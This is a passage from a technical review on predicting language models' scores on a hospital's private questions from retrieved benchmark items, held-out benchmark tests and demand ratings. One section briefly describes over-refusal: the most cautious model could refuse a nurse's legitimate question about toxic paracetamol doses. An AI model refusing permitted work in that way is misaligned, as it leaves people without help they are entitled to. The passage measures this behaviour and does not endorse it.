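Retrieved items can rank models differently from the target because they use **a different format or scoring rule**, as in the reversal on Hinduism from the first section. The dedicated test has multiple-choice questions, such as one about which gods are associated with a flying elephant. The search also returned an item on how to learn about ancient Hinduism from HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a text continues. A model can know a lot about the gods and still be poor at picking the right continuation.

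Open-ended items also cause trouble because many have no single correct answer. For these, the researchers compared each model's answer with one from a fixed reference model, and counted a win as 1 and a tie or loss as 0. Suppose model A answers 60% of factual questions correctly and wins 30% of these comparisons, while model B answers 50% correctly and wins 60%. A is better on a factual test, but on a retrieved set with equal numbers of factual and open-ended items, B scores 55% and A scores 45%.

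Retrieved tasks can reflect different ideas of the same skill. The request "Solving Puzzles" retrieved two very different tasks. One lists coloured objects in a row on a desk and asks how many to the right of the pencil are not gold, which requires keeping track of positions. In the other, someone who has never done a crossword asks for help with one, so the model has to explain something to a beginner.

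A retrieved test set may measure recall when the target requires application. One programming item asks for a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Another describes a job interview in which the candidate has already found an algorithm for the interviewer's question. A model may have memorized a standard solution and still do badly when it has to apply the idea in a situation. A hospital would face the same problem if it used exam questions about a drug's maximum dose to choose a model for adjusting individual patients' doses.

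A relevance check can miss all three problems, because the items are on the right subject. The hospital can reduce the effect of scoring rules by retrieving only items with the same format and grading type as its own questions. The other two problems are harder to filter out automatically, so someone would have to read a sample of the neighbours.

### Do capability tests with the same label agree?

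Desai and colleagues examined how common such disagreements are among whole benchmarks. They labeled each benchmark by what its creators said it measured, such as reasoning, knowledge, refusal or bias. They excluded the four benchmarks with too little separation and four with answer-format problems, then calculated Spearman's rho between the model rankings for every pair of the remaining 48.

Benchmarks with the same capability label generally ranked models similarly. But reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as closely as they agreed with each other, and the same was true of most other labels. Only summarisation benchmarks ranked models differently from the rest.

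They also analyzed individual answers by fitting two statistical models to each pair of benchmarks. One gave each language model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. They measured how well each statistical model predicted withheld answers using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate abilities improve the predictions, the two benchmarks probably measure different things.

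| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

The gain from pairing a knowledge benchmark with a reasoning benchmark falls between the gains from pairing two knowledge benchmarks and pairing two reasoning benchmarks, so the labels do not seem to separate two distinct abilities.

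Someone who only needs a rough ranking may get one from almost any set of capability questions. However, Desai and colleagues did not correct for general strength, and much of the agreement probably arose because their open models ranged so widely in size, from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters. Among BenchBrowser's eight models of similar size, a label or a shared subject was often not enough for a test set to rank the models as the target did.

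### Safety tests

Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. For refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising harmful content), many correlations were close to zero or negative. A word such as "bias" may cover several distinct properties, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. Whatever the reason, the model that looks least biased on a retrieved benchmark may look among the most biased on the target.

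Some safety benchmarks track general ability instead. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, had an average correlation 0.15 higher with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

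Test sets with similar text can rank models very differently. For example, a model scores well on refusal benchmarks by declining harmful requests, and on over-refusal benchmarks by answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Suppose a nurse asks how much paracetamol is toxic for a child. The nearest source item might be a request for help with poisoning someone. The most cautious model would do best on that item but might refuse to answer the nurse.

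### Format and test conditions

A benchmark's design can affect rankings more than its stated subject does. Desai and colleagues split bias benchmarks into questions about gender and race, and found that the gender and race parts of the same benchmark agreed more closely than the gender parts of different benchmarks.

They then tried to separate the effects of label and scoring format among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. When they regressed the correlations between benchmarks on shared format and shared label, the coefficients were 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label. When they classified format only by whether a benchmark uses a language model as judge, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of label disappeared.

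However, the data can barely separate the two explanations, because all but one of the refusal benchmarks use a language model as judge and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks do. The exception is a multiple-choice refusal test, which ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks did than like the other refusal benchmarks did. This fits the idea that format matters, but it is only one test.

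Even the same benchmark can rank models differently under different conditions. The evaluation by Desai and colleagues had 14 benchmarks and three models in common with HELM, an earlier large evaluation. The three models ranked differently on four of those benchmarks. HELM showed the models worked examples before each question and Desai and colleagues did not, so some models gave answers in a form that the automatic grading did not recognise. On one of the four, bAbI, the instructions asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed a two-word answer, such as "west north", and 47 models scored zero on those questions.

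If a hospital collects published results from several sources, its ranking of models could therefore depend partly on who tested them. For each source item, it should use only results from evaluations that tested all the candidate models in the same way.

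## When the target differs from every benchmark in the pool

In most of the tests so far, the target questions came from benchmarks that were also in the source pool, but the hospital's questions come from no public benchmark. Researchers can imitate the hospital's situation with a held-out benchmark test, in which they remove a whole benchmark from the pool, predict models' results on it from the remaining benchmarks, and compare the predictions with the actual results.

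### Kinds of domain shift

Domain shift is one name for several problems, and a method that repairs one of them may do nothing for another.

| What differs | Example | What can repair the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of familiar tasks | The hospital asks more about drug doses than medical exams do | Neighbour averaging or importance weighting |
| The tasks themselves | Questions about the hospital's own procedures | New results on such tasks |
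| Difficulty | Exams ask about patients with one illness, the hospital about patients with several | A measure of difficulty and enough hard source items |
| Answer format or scoring rule | The hospital wants written answers, and the exams are multiple-choice | Source items with the same format and grading, or regrading the model's stored answers |
| Exposure in training | The model has seen the exam questions but not the hospital's | Source items that the model cannot have seen |

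A different mix of question types is the easiest difference to correct, because neighbour averaging and importance weighting already adjust for it, as long as the model's success rate on each type stays the same. When the pool lacks some of the target's tasks, the hospital can only calculate a range for the model's score, as in the earlier example of its local procedures.

A method can account for harder tasks only if its embeddings reflect difficulty. Suppose the pool has 90 easy and 10 hard questions about drug doses, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right. All the hospital's dosing questions are hard. If the embeddings separate hard questions from easy ones, the neighbours will be the 10 hard items, and the estimate will be 40%. If the embeddings reflect only the subject, the neighbours will be a mixture, and the estimate will be about 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 ×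 40% = 85%. An evaluator could not detect this problem from the distances, because the hospital's questions would lie among the pool's dosing questions.

A simple correction can adjust for guessing when the number of answer options changes. Suppose a model scores 70% on questions with four options, and it either knows the answer or guesses at random. If it knows a share c of the answers, its score is c + (1 − c) / 4, so c is 60%. It should then score 0.60 + 0.40 / 10 = 64% with ten options, and 60% if it has to write the answer without any options. Real models also rule out implausible options, so their scores could drop further when they have to write the answer. The correction does not account for differences in grading, which Diddee and colleagues found can even reverse the order of models.

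### An early test on 29 datasets

In 2023, Shnitzer and colleagues ran a held-out test on 29 datasets from HELM, with 9,946 items in total. The tasks included answering law-school admission questions, recognising complaints on Twitter, and deciding whether two database entries describe the same product. They had results for 18 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They removed each dataset in turn, scored the models using their results on neighbours in the other 28, and chose the model with the best score.

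The table shows the chosen model's accuracy on the removed dataset, averaged over the 29 tests. S1, S2 and S3 are the scoring rules from the third section, and S3 includes the fallback to the best model overall, which was Llama 2 70B. The last column gives Spearman's rho between the models' scores and their actual accuracies.

| Way of choosing a model | Accuracy of the chosen model | Tests in which it chose Llama 2 70B | Spearman's rho |
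|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (average of neighbours) | 66.2% | 17% | 0.465 |
| S2 (count of favourable verdicts) | 67.6% | 10% | 0.468 |
| S3 with an estimated p | 69.4% | 48% | 0.492 |
| S3 with the true p | 73.5% | 22% | 0.596 |
| Always Llama 2 70B | 68.8% | 100% | – |
| Best possible choice | 77.3% | 21% | – |

Both simple uses of neighbours did worse than always choosing Llama 2 70B. S3 did 0.6 points better, but it also chose Llama 2 70B in about half of the tests, so the models it chose in the other half were only about 1.2 points more accurate on average. Eleven of the datasets had just 40 items, so a single answer changed a model's accuracy on them by 2.5 points. The 0.6-point gain is too small to show that neighbours improved the choice.

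Llama 2 70B was the best model in only 21% of the tests, so better choices existed. S3 found more of them when the researchers gave it p, the true accuracy of its verdicts, for each model. But the hospital could only know the true p by grading each model's answers to its own questions, and it could then identify the best model directly from those grades.

On unfamiliar datasets, the neighbours' verdicts on individual items were right 59% of the time, averaged over models and datasets. The researchers attribute this low figure to the variety of the tasks. Predicting success for every model on every item would have been just as accurate, because the 18 models' average accuracy was 59.3%.

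### Distance and a few labelled items

Shnitzer and colleagues then gave the method a little information about the target by moving 5% of each removed dataset's items, up to 50, back into the pool along with the models' results on them. This meant 2 items for the smallest datasets and 50 for the largest. The accuracy of the verdicts rose from 59% to 65%, and all three scoring rules led to better model choices.

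A few target items can help this much because they share the instructions, answer options and grading of the rest of the dataset. A labelled tweet is a much better guide to another tweet in the same test than a law question is. As the researchers added more target items, S1 began to choose better models than S3. Their explanation is that the neighbours' success rates became accurate enough to use directly, so S3's correction was no longer an advantage.

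When the choice was limited to models with up to 13 billion parameters, S1 and S2 could use 2 to 40 labelled items per dataset to choose ones that matched Llama 2 70B. The results varied considerably with the random choice of items, however, so a hospital that grades only a handful of answers could end up choosing a weaker model.

In the same experiments, the correlation between a model's S3 and its actual accuracy was close to 1 at small distances and sometimes much lower at large ones. But many of the small distances occurred because the researchers had put target items into the pool, which also supplied results from the target itself. The experiments therefore do not separate the effect of distance from the effect of having those results, and an unlabelled target at the same distance may be harder to predict.

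Another of their tests avoids this problem but is easier because the new instructions come from the same collection as the old ones. They used the results of 11 models on 100,000 instructions to choose a model for each of 5,000 new instructions. Overall, the chosen models' answers were hardly better than those of the best single model. On new instructions with close neighbours, the answers were nearly as good as those from the best possible choices. This suggests that distance is informative within one collection, although the gap from the best possible choices could also shrink because the models differ less on such instructions.

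### Why questions on one topic can have different success rates

JE-IRT, the method of Yao and colleagues described in the fourth section, gives each question a vector, Q, whose direction represents its topic and whose length represents its difficulty. A small neural network, trained on models' past results, computes Q from an ordinary text embedding of the question. Each language model also has a vector, M, learned from its results.

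The model's ability on a topic is the length of M's projection onto the direction of Q, or (M · Q) / |Q|. The predicted chance of a correct answer depends on this ability minus the question's difficulty:

P = σ((M · Q) / |Q| − |Q|)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when ability equals difficulty.

Suppose a model has the vector (2, 1), an easy dosing question has (1, 0) and a hard one has (3, 0). The questions point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1, and the model's ability on both is 2. The model's chance of success is σ(2 − 1) = 73% on the easy question and σ(2 − 3) = 27% on the hard one.

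The researchers prove a limit on how far the predicted chances for two questions can differ. If the cosine similarity of their vectors is 1 − ε, then:

|P₁ − P₂| ≤ ¼ × (√(2ε) × |M| + | |Q₁| − |Q₂| |)

The proof has two steps. First, the logistic curve's slope is at most ¼, so the difference in chances is at most a quarter of the difference in (ability − difficulty). Second, the difference in ability is at most √(2ε) × |M|, because √(2ε) is the distance between two unit vectors with cosine similarity 1 − ε.

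In the example, ε is 0 and the lengths differ by 2, so the limit is 50 points, and the actual difference is 46. Questions on similar topics are therefore guaranteed similar chances only if they are also about equally difficult. Even if the two questions had the same length, a small difference in direction, such as a cosine similarity of 0.96, could make the predicted chances for this model differ by up to 16 points.

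The limit applies to the method's predictions, not to the model's actual success rates, and only to vectors that the method has learned. The length of an ordinary embedding need not reflect difficulty. The learned lengths do contain useful information. Yao and colleagues used length alone to separate wrong answers from right ones on questions from benchmarks the method had been trained on, and the AUC was 0.73 to 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

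They also found pairs of questions with similar wording and very different results. In one question from Social IQA, a test about everyday social situations, Sydney leaves someone's phone on the edge of a desk. In another, Riley watches a stranger warily because he looks different. Both ask how the reader would describe the person, but most of the models answered only one of them correctly, and the learned vectors for the two questions point in roughly opposite directions.

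A language model's internal activations as it reads a question also provide information about the question's difficulty. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) used open models' activations at the end of the question, before any answer, to predict which models would get it right. The method can use one model's activations to predict another model's success, so it also works for closed models.

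On 9,662 questions and 11 strong models, the average AUC was 0.856 for the activation-based method and 0.789 for nearest neighbours. On a collection with 20 small models, it was 0.826 and 0.733. A trained network that used ordinary question embeddings reached 0.804 on the first collection and 0.760 on the second, so most of the improvement probably came from the activations rather than the training. These results show that ordinary embeddings miss useful information. However, the test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, so activations may be less useful on a new benchmark.

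### Ten benchmarks, each held out

Yao and colleagues also took the 112 models and ten benchmarks from their earlier comparison with nearest neighbours, removed one benchmark at a time from the training data, and predicted the models' answers to its questions. Prediction accuracy fell only slightly for MathQA (mathematics) and LogiQA (logic), but much more for PIQA (physical common sense) and MMLU.

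To test whether the questions could predict the drops, the researchers measured each benchmark's alignment with the others, defined as the cosine similarity between the average direction of its question vectors and the average direction for all the other benchmarks combined. Benchmarks with high alignment, such as LogiQA and MathQA, tended to have small drops, while PIQA and GSM8K had lower alignment and larger drops.

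GPQA fits this pattern. With one text embedding, its alignment was 0.61 and accuracy fell substantially. With another, its alignment was 0.85 and accuracy fell much less. The same target can therefore be close to the pool's benchmarks or far from them, depending on which embedding the evaluator uses.

MMLU is the main exception. Its alignment was 0.73 with one embedding and 0.93 with the other, but the drop was large. According to the paper, MMLU covers many subjects, some of which the other benchmarks hardly touch, and averaging hides these gaps. A hospital with equally varied questions should check how well the benchmarks cover each one instead of relying on an average.

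It is also unclear whether the hospital could use this warning. ASDiv, a set of school mathematics problems, had low alignment, which the researchers attribute to the models averaging only about 4% accuracy on it. A benchmark's scores can influence its question vectors only if those scores were in the training data, so the alignment figures may partly reflect results that would be missing for a new target.

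Zhuang, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran a different held-out test on the same models and benchmarks in *EmbedLLM*. They learned a vector for each model from its answers on nine benchmarks, then split the models at random into two groups. They used one group's actual scores on the tenth benchmark to fit a linear formula from vectors to scores, and used the formula to predict the other group's scores. They repeated this with 100 random splits and counted how often the predicted and actual scores had a statistically significant Kendall's tau.

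The table sets these counts beside the alignment figures, which are for two text embeddings, ModernBERT and a sentence-transformer.

| Held-out benchmark | Alignment, ModernBERT | Alignment, sentence-transformer | Splits with a significant tau (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA | 0.97 | 0.96 | 100 |
| LogiQA | 0.97 | 0.97 | 100 |
| MedMCQA | 0.96 | 0.97 | 100 |
| PIQA | 0.71 | 0.17 | 98 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.94 | 0.95 | 96 |
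| MMLU | 0.93 | 0.73 | 94 |
| GSM8K | 0.36 | 0.52 | 93 |
| GPQA | 0.85 | 0.61 | 10 |
| ASDiv | 0.41 | 0.60 | 6 |
| Social IQA | 0.92 | 0.92 | 3 |

Seven of the ten benchmarks had a significant result in nearly every split. The counts for ASDiv and Social IQA are about what chance would produce, since a test at the 5% level should give roughly five false positives in 100.

The most striking cases are PIQA, MMLU and GSM8K. When JE-IRT had no training data from these benchmarks, its predictions of individual answers became clearly worse, but Zhuang and colleagues could still rank the models on them. One reason is that general strength makes rankings easier to predict than individual answers. Another is that the formula used other models' scores on the target, which the hospital doesn't have, to account for the benchmark's difficulty.

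A statistically significant tau also shows only that the predicted order is better than random. The tau can still be far from perfect, and the prediction may not identify the best of three similar models. The test doesn't compare the predicted order with a ranking by the models' average scores on the other nine benchmarks, which might have been just as accurate.

The failures have more than one cause. Most models did badly on Social IQA, and their scores were so close together that there was little variation to predict. The same may be true of ASDiv, where average accuracy was about 4%. Such low accuracy on school mathematics could result from the answer format or the grading, in which case it would be a poor measure of the models' mathematical ability.

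The shift to GPQA seems to be more one of difficulty. When Zhuang and colleagues added other benchmarks to the training data one at a time, predictions for GPQA became worse overall. They conclude that the ability to answer simpler questions does not carry over to harder ones. Alternatively, most of these models may have been close to guessing on GPQA, which would leave no stable differences to predict.

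The same experiment shows the value of a broad and relevant pool. Adding MMLU improved the predictions for other benchmarks the most, probably because it covers so many subjects. Adding one of the three mathematics benchmarks also tended to improve the predictions for the others. For example, adding GSM8K improved the predictions for MathQA, and adding MathQA improved those for ASDiv. The result on MedMCQA is encouraging for the hospital, because MedMCQA consists of medical exam questions and its rankings were significant in every split. However, its questions are multiple-choice, unlike the hospital's.

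### From one set of subjects to another

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) tests assessors, which are programs that warn users which questions a model will probably get wrong. The researchers trained assessors on models' MMLU-Pro results, then applied them to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks. Thirty-eight models had results on both benchmarks. For each model, the researchers combined four ways of turning text into numbers with three kinds of classifier.

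Prediction was weak even on unseen MMLU-Pro questions. Most assessors were only slightly better or worse than guessing, and the best had an AUC of about 0.7. Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, especially in calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual success rates. Poor calibration can bias a predicted score. If an assessor gives a model an 80% chance on questions that the model gets right only 60% of the time, its average prediction for those questions will be too high.

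The researchers also measured what share of questions a user could safely give to a model. If the hospital accepts an error rate of 20%, it would use the model only for questions with a high enough predicted chance of success. The measure is the largest share of questions it could give the model without exceeding that error rate. This share was smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, and different pairs of model and assessor performed best there.

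The change in the top results is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the best pairs on MMLU-Pro used GPT-4o, which had no results on BIG-Bench Hard and so could not appear there. The share also depends on the models' accuracy, not just on the assessor. The poorer calibration is therefore clearer evidence that the assessors did not transfer.

The assessors' mistakes on MMLU-Pro suggest that they had learned to rely on a question's length and subject. Among the questions GPT-4o got wrong, those to which its assessor had given the highest chance of success were short and often seemed straightforward to the researchers. The questions on which it wrongly predicted failure were very long, and many were about law or engineering. For instance, it gave GPT-4o a 35% chance of success on a long question about taking cash out of the United States, which GPT-4o answered correctly. An assessor that relies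 on length and subject could easily fail on a benchmark where they relate differently to difficulty.

Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) had earlier tested more varied shifts in *100 instances is all you need*. They tried to predict a new model's answers after testing it on only 100 reference items. They trained a general assessor on earlier models' results and gave it the new model's results on those 100 items. For comparison, they trained a separate assessor for each new model on its results across thousands of items.

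They used two collections. One contained 37,529 reasoning questions from 22 datasets, with results for 14 OpenAI models, and the other had 4,285 questions from HELM Lite, a smaller version of HELM, with results for 30 models. Besides a random split, they made seven splits in which the test questions covered different subjects or skills from the training questions:

| Collection | Subjects or skills in the test set only |
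|---|---|
| Reasoning questions | Arithmetic |
| Reasoning questions | Causal reasoning |
| Reasoning questions | Logical, spatial, analogical and several other kinds of reasoning |
| Reasoning questions | World knowledge and common sense |
| HELM Lite | Mathematics |
| HELM Lite | Legal questions |
| HELM Lite | Common sense, medical exams and most MMLU subjects |

On the random splits, 100 reference items worked almost as well as the full training data. On the other seven splits, predictions were generally poor. Even assessors trained on thousands of the model's own results sometimes predicted poorly, so more results from the wrong subjects did not solve the problem.

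The two reported exceptions are the arithmetic split and the HELM Lite split with medical exams, and neither is very reassuring. On the arithmetic split, a version of the method with randomly chosen reference items had an AUC below 0.4, which is worse than guessing. The medical split combined several datasets, which may have differed in difficulty. An assessor could have done well there by recognising the easy datasets, without predicting which medical questions a model would miss.

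More detailed methods also had no consistent advantage on unfamiliar subjects. OpenAI's embeddings usually gave the best predictions on familiar data, but often did worse than the much older Word2Vec on the new subjects. Assessors trained on all of a model's results sometimes did worse than those trained on only the 100 reference items. The researchers suggest that the assessors had fitted patterns specific to their training data. The researchers had also chosen the settings on questions similar to the training questions, and they recommend validating on data from a different source. This supports choosing k and the embedding model by holding out whole benchmarks.

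Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest that language models may be inherently hard to predict because their answers are partly random. That is unlikely to be the main reason, at least for newer models, because Lu and colleagues found that the differences between models on individual questions were largely stable across repeated attempts.

These studies trained classifiers instead of averaging neighbours, but the held-out tests by Torti and colleagues give little reason to expect averaging to do much better.

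### Questions the model has already seen

Questions and answers from a public benchmark can end up in a language model's training data, a problem known as contamination, even if the benchmark was held out from the prediction method. The model may then answer a question from memory without being able to answer similar ones.

Suppose a model can answer 60% of clinical questions without having memorised them, and has also memorised a random quarter of the public ones. Its success rate is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 70% on the public questions, but 60% on the hospital's private questions. An estimate from neighbouring benchmarks would be 10 points too high even if they matched the hospital's questions perfectly in subject, difficulty and format.

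Contamination can also change how models rank. A second model that has memorised none of the public questions and answers 65% of them correctly will look worse than the first, although it would do better for the hospital.

Neither distance nor importance weighting can correct for contamination, because the difference lies in what the model has seen, not in the questions. Retrieval could make the problem worse if the closest matches are textbook questions that appear on many websites. The safest source items are private ones or ones published after the model's training data was collected. If the pool has both older and newer neighbours, the hospital can compare the model's success on the two groups. A large gap could be a sign of contamination, but it could also arise because newer benchmarks are often harder.

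The held-out tests above don't measure this effect, because they only compare public benchmarks with other public benchmarks. If models had memorised parts of both, prediction would look easier in these tests than it is for private questions. A direct test would compare results on public questions with results on newly written questions of the same kind and difficulty.

### Tasks with many steps

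The held-out tests also cover only tasks that a model answers in a single response. Pacchiardi and colleagues say their approach could be applied to agents, but they tested it only on question sets. Agent tasks may well be harder to predict, because small errors in judging a model's reliability can accumulate over many steps.

Suppose a task has 20 independent steps, all of which must succeed. A model that succeeds on 95% of steps will complete the task 36% of the time, since 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36. At 90% per step, that falls to 12%. A 5-point error in the estimated success rate per step therefore becomes a 24-point error for the whole task. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, which would reduce this effect, but how well they do so may also differ between the source tasks and the target.

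The target may also differ from the benchmarks in the software around the model. Two tasks with nearly the same description may give the agent different tools, time limits or permissions, and an embedding of the description would not reflect these differences. A hospital that wants to predict how an agent will handle its appointment system should look for source results with similar tools, time limits and permissions, as well as similar instructions.

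## Measuring similarity by demands or by model results

Text embeddings reflect a question's subject better than its difficulty. An evaluator can instead compare what questions require of a model or how models perform on them. Comparing requirements takes only the target questions, but comparing performance takes graded answers to at least some of them, which the hospital does not have.

### Rating what each question requires

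A demand profile rates how much of each ability a question requires. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) describes 18 scales for these ratings, each running from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as comprehension, logical reasoning and judging the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover fields of knowledge, with medicine included under applied sciences.

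The last two scales cover other things that make a question harder. Atypicality is high for questions that are unlikely to have appeared in textbooks or on the internet, so this scale helps account for contamination. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to answer. Ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten are right, have a higher volume than one addition but need no more quantitative reasoning. A 19th number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

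The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using written instructions with three example questions for each level. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions, then discussed them and agreed on a joint rating for each. GPT-4o's agreement with the joint ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. The five people's agreement with each other before the discussion averaged 0.83.

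Suppose the hospital's set includes these two invented questions about warfarin, a blood thinner:

- A patient takes 5 mg of warfarin a day. What is the total dose over a week?
- A patient takes 5 mg of warfarin a day. What should the dose be if she starts amiodarone?

An embedding model would probably place them close together. But the first needs only one multiplication, while the second requires knowing that amiodarone, a heart drug, strengthens warfarin's effect. Their ratings might look like this:

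| Scale | Total over a week | Dose with amiodarone |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of applied sciences | 0 | 4 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1 | 2 |
| Judging the limits of one's knowledge | 0 | 3 |

Zhou and colleagues also place each language model on the same scales. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. They estimate it from questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences and correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate. Adding many more of the hardest questions would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3, because the estimate uses the success rate at each level.

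Comparing abilities with demands can explain why scores differ so much within one subject. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, it scored 61.8% on the easy part and 13.3% on the hard part. The model's ability in quantitative reasoning was 4.5. A typical GSM8K question has a demand of 2 on that scale, while typical problems in the hard part of OlymMATH have reasoning demands of about 4 and sometimes 5. The two parts of OlymMATH have similar profiles except for their reasoning demands, but the model's scores on them differ by 48.5 points, so neighbours from the easy part would be a poor guide to results on the hard part.

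### Demand ratings compared with embeddings and fine-tuning

To predict success on single questions, Zhou and colleagues used the 19 numbers to train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, for each of 15 language models. They compared these forests with two kinds of predictor that use the question's text: a random forest that used GloVe word vectors averaged over the question, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success.

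They used AUC to measure discrimination, or how well the predictions separate the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They measured calibration by grouping similar predictions and averaging the gap between predicted and actual success rates. Perfect calibration gives an error of 0.

The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. "New tasks" means the researchers withheld whole tasks from training, and "new benchmarks" that they withheld whole benchmarks.

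| Measure | Test questions | Demand ratings | Word vectors | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | Familiar benchmarks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| AUC | New tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| AUC | New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| Calibration error | Familiar benchmarks | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Calibration error | New tasks | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| Calibration error | New benchmarks | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

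On familiar benchmarks, the demand ratings discriminated no better than the fine-tuned model, though they were better calibrated. They discriminated better when the tasks or benchmarks were new.

The word vectors did worse than guessing on new benchmarks, with an AUC of 0.398 for GPT-4o. This can happen if a predictor learns from one benchmark that mathematics questions are easy and is then used on a much harder one.

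The comparison may still understate how well embeddings can predict results, because GloVe is an old and simple method. But newer embeddings would not necessarily have done better. When Pacchiardi and colleagues tested unfamiliar subjects, OpenAI's embeddings often predicted less well than Word2Vec, which is also old. The comparison also used random forests instead of averaging neighbours, so it does not directly test nearest-neighbour prediction.

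The hospital's predicted score could be off by more than 3.7 points even if the calibration error is 0.037. Suppose a predictor gives the model a 70% chance of answering each question correctly in two benchmarks of the same size, and the model scores 60% on one and 80% on the other. The calibration error over both together is zero, but each predicted score is 10 points off. Zhou and colleagues report one calibration error for each model, not for each benchmark.

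Predictions also worsened more for strong reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUC of the demand-based predictor fell from 0.853 on familiar benchmarks to 0.710 on new ones, while for GPT-4o it fell from 0.882 to 0.826. The researchers think this is partly because their collection has too few extremely hard questions. Current models are much stronger than o1, so predicting their results would probably require harder source questions and scales that go further above 5.

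Once the ratings exist, the method takes little compute. Training took 4 seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama. Most of the effort goes into producing the ratings. For its 2,000 questions, the hospital would need 36,000 ratings on the 18 scales, plus 2,000 for unguessability. It would also need the candidate model's results on a collection of source questions rated the same way.

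### How much comes from difficulty alone

A single difficulty rating gives some of the benefit of the full set of ratings. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. Predictions from this rating alone had an AUC of 0.699 on new benchmarks, slightly above the fine-tuned Llama's 0.692, but their calibration error was 0.090, more than twice that of predictions from the full set.

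Six of the 19 numbers gave an AUC of 0.742, almost as high as the 0.747 for all 19. The researchers chose those six partly because they had mattered most for predictions on the same collection, so another collection might need different ones. Atypicality, volume and unguessability alone gave 0.644. A small model can also do the rating, since ratings from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave 0.714.

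The hospital could combine demand ratings with text retrieval by searching for source questions on the same subject with similar demand profiles. Zhou and colleagues used distances between profiles to shrink their collection. They removed 62% of the questions, all of which had many close neighbours, and the models' ability profiles barely changed. This is only weak evidence that questions with similar demands are interchangeable, because a random sample of the same size might have given similar ability profiles.

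Demand profiles can also reveal gaps in a benchmark's coverage before anyone runs a model on it. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculation. Zhou and colleagues checked whether its demands on each scale were high enough on average, and varied enough, to separate weaker models from stronger ones. Only the scale for attention and scanning met both conditions. A hospital that used MedCalcBench to predict success on difficult calculations might mostly learn how well a model finds details in a patient's notes.

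### Tasks that rank models alike

The most direct way to find tasks with similar results is to compare models' results on them. In *Vygotsky Distance*, Surkov and Yamshchikov (2024) count the pairs of models that change order between two tasks and scale the count to between 0 and 1. They named the measure after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky because it describes tasks by how learners perform on them.

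Suppose four models rank A, B, C, D on a medical exam and B, A, C, D on a reading test. One of the six pairs of models changes order, so the distance is 1/6, or 0.17. When there are no ties, Kendall's tau is 1 minus twice this distance, or 0.67.

Tasks of the same type can be far apart on this measure. GLUE, an older collection of language tasks, contains several tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Most were close together, but one, RTE, was far from the rest. Some tests of this type were even farther from each other than from a test of whether a text is positive or negative.

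Surkov and Yamshchikov also used models' scores on some tasks in a collection to predict which of two models would have the higher average on the remaining tasks. For almost every split size, at least one of their three prediction methods was right at least 80% of the time. Differences in the models' general strength could explain much of this accuracy.

The measure cannot be used if no models have been tested on the target task, because it needs a ranking of models on both tasks. Testing a few models would not be enough either. With three models there are only three pairs, so without ties the distance can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. If the hospital had tested a dozen older models on the same questions last year, it could use the measure to find the benchmarks that ranked those models most similarly, then check how newer models do on those benchmarks.

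Even a distance of zero only supports predictions of rankings, not of scores.

### Shared answers instead of shared skills

Questions can also have similar results because they share a correct answer. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found this pattern in the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard. Their method places models and questions on a two-dimensional map and predicts success from three quantities:

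P = σ(overall strength of the model + easiness of the question − distance between them)

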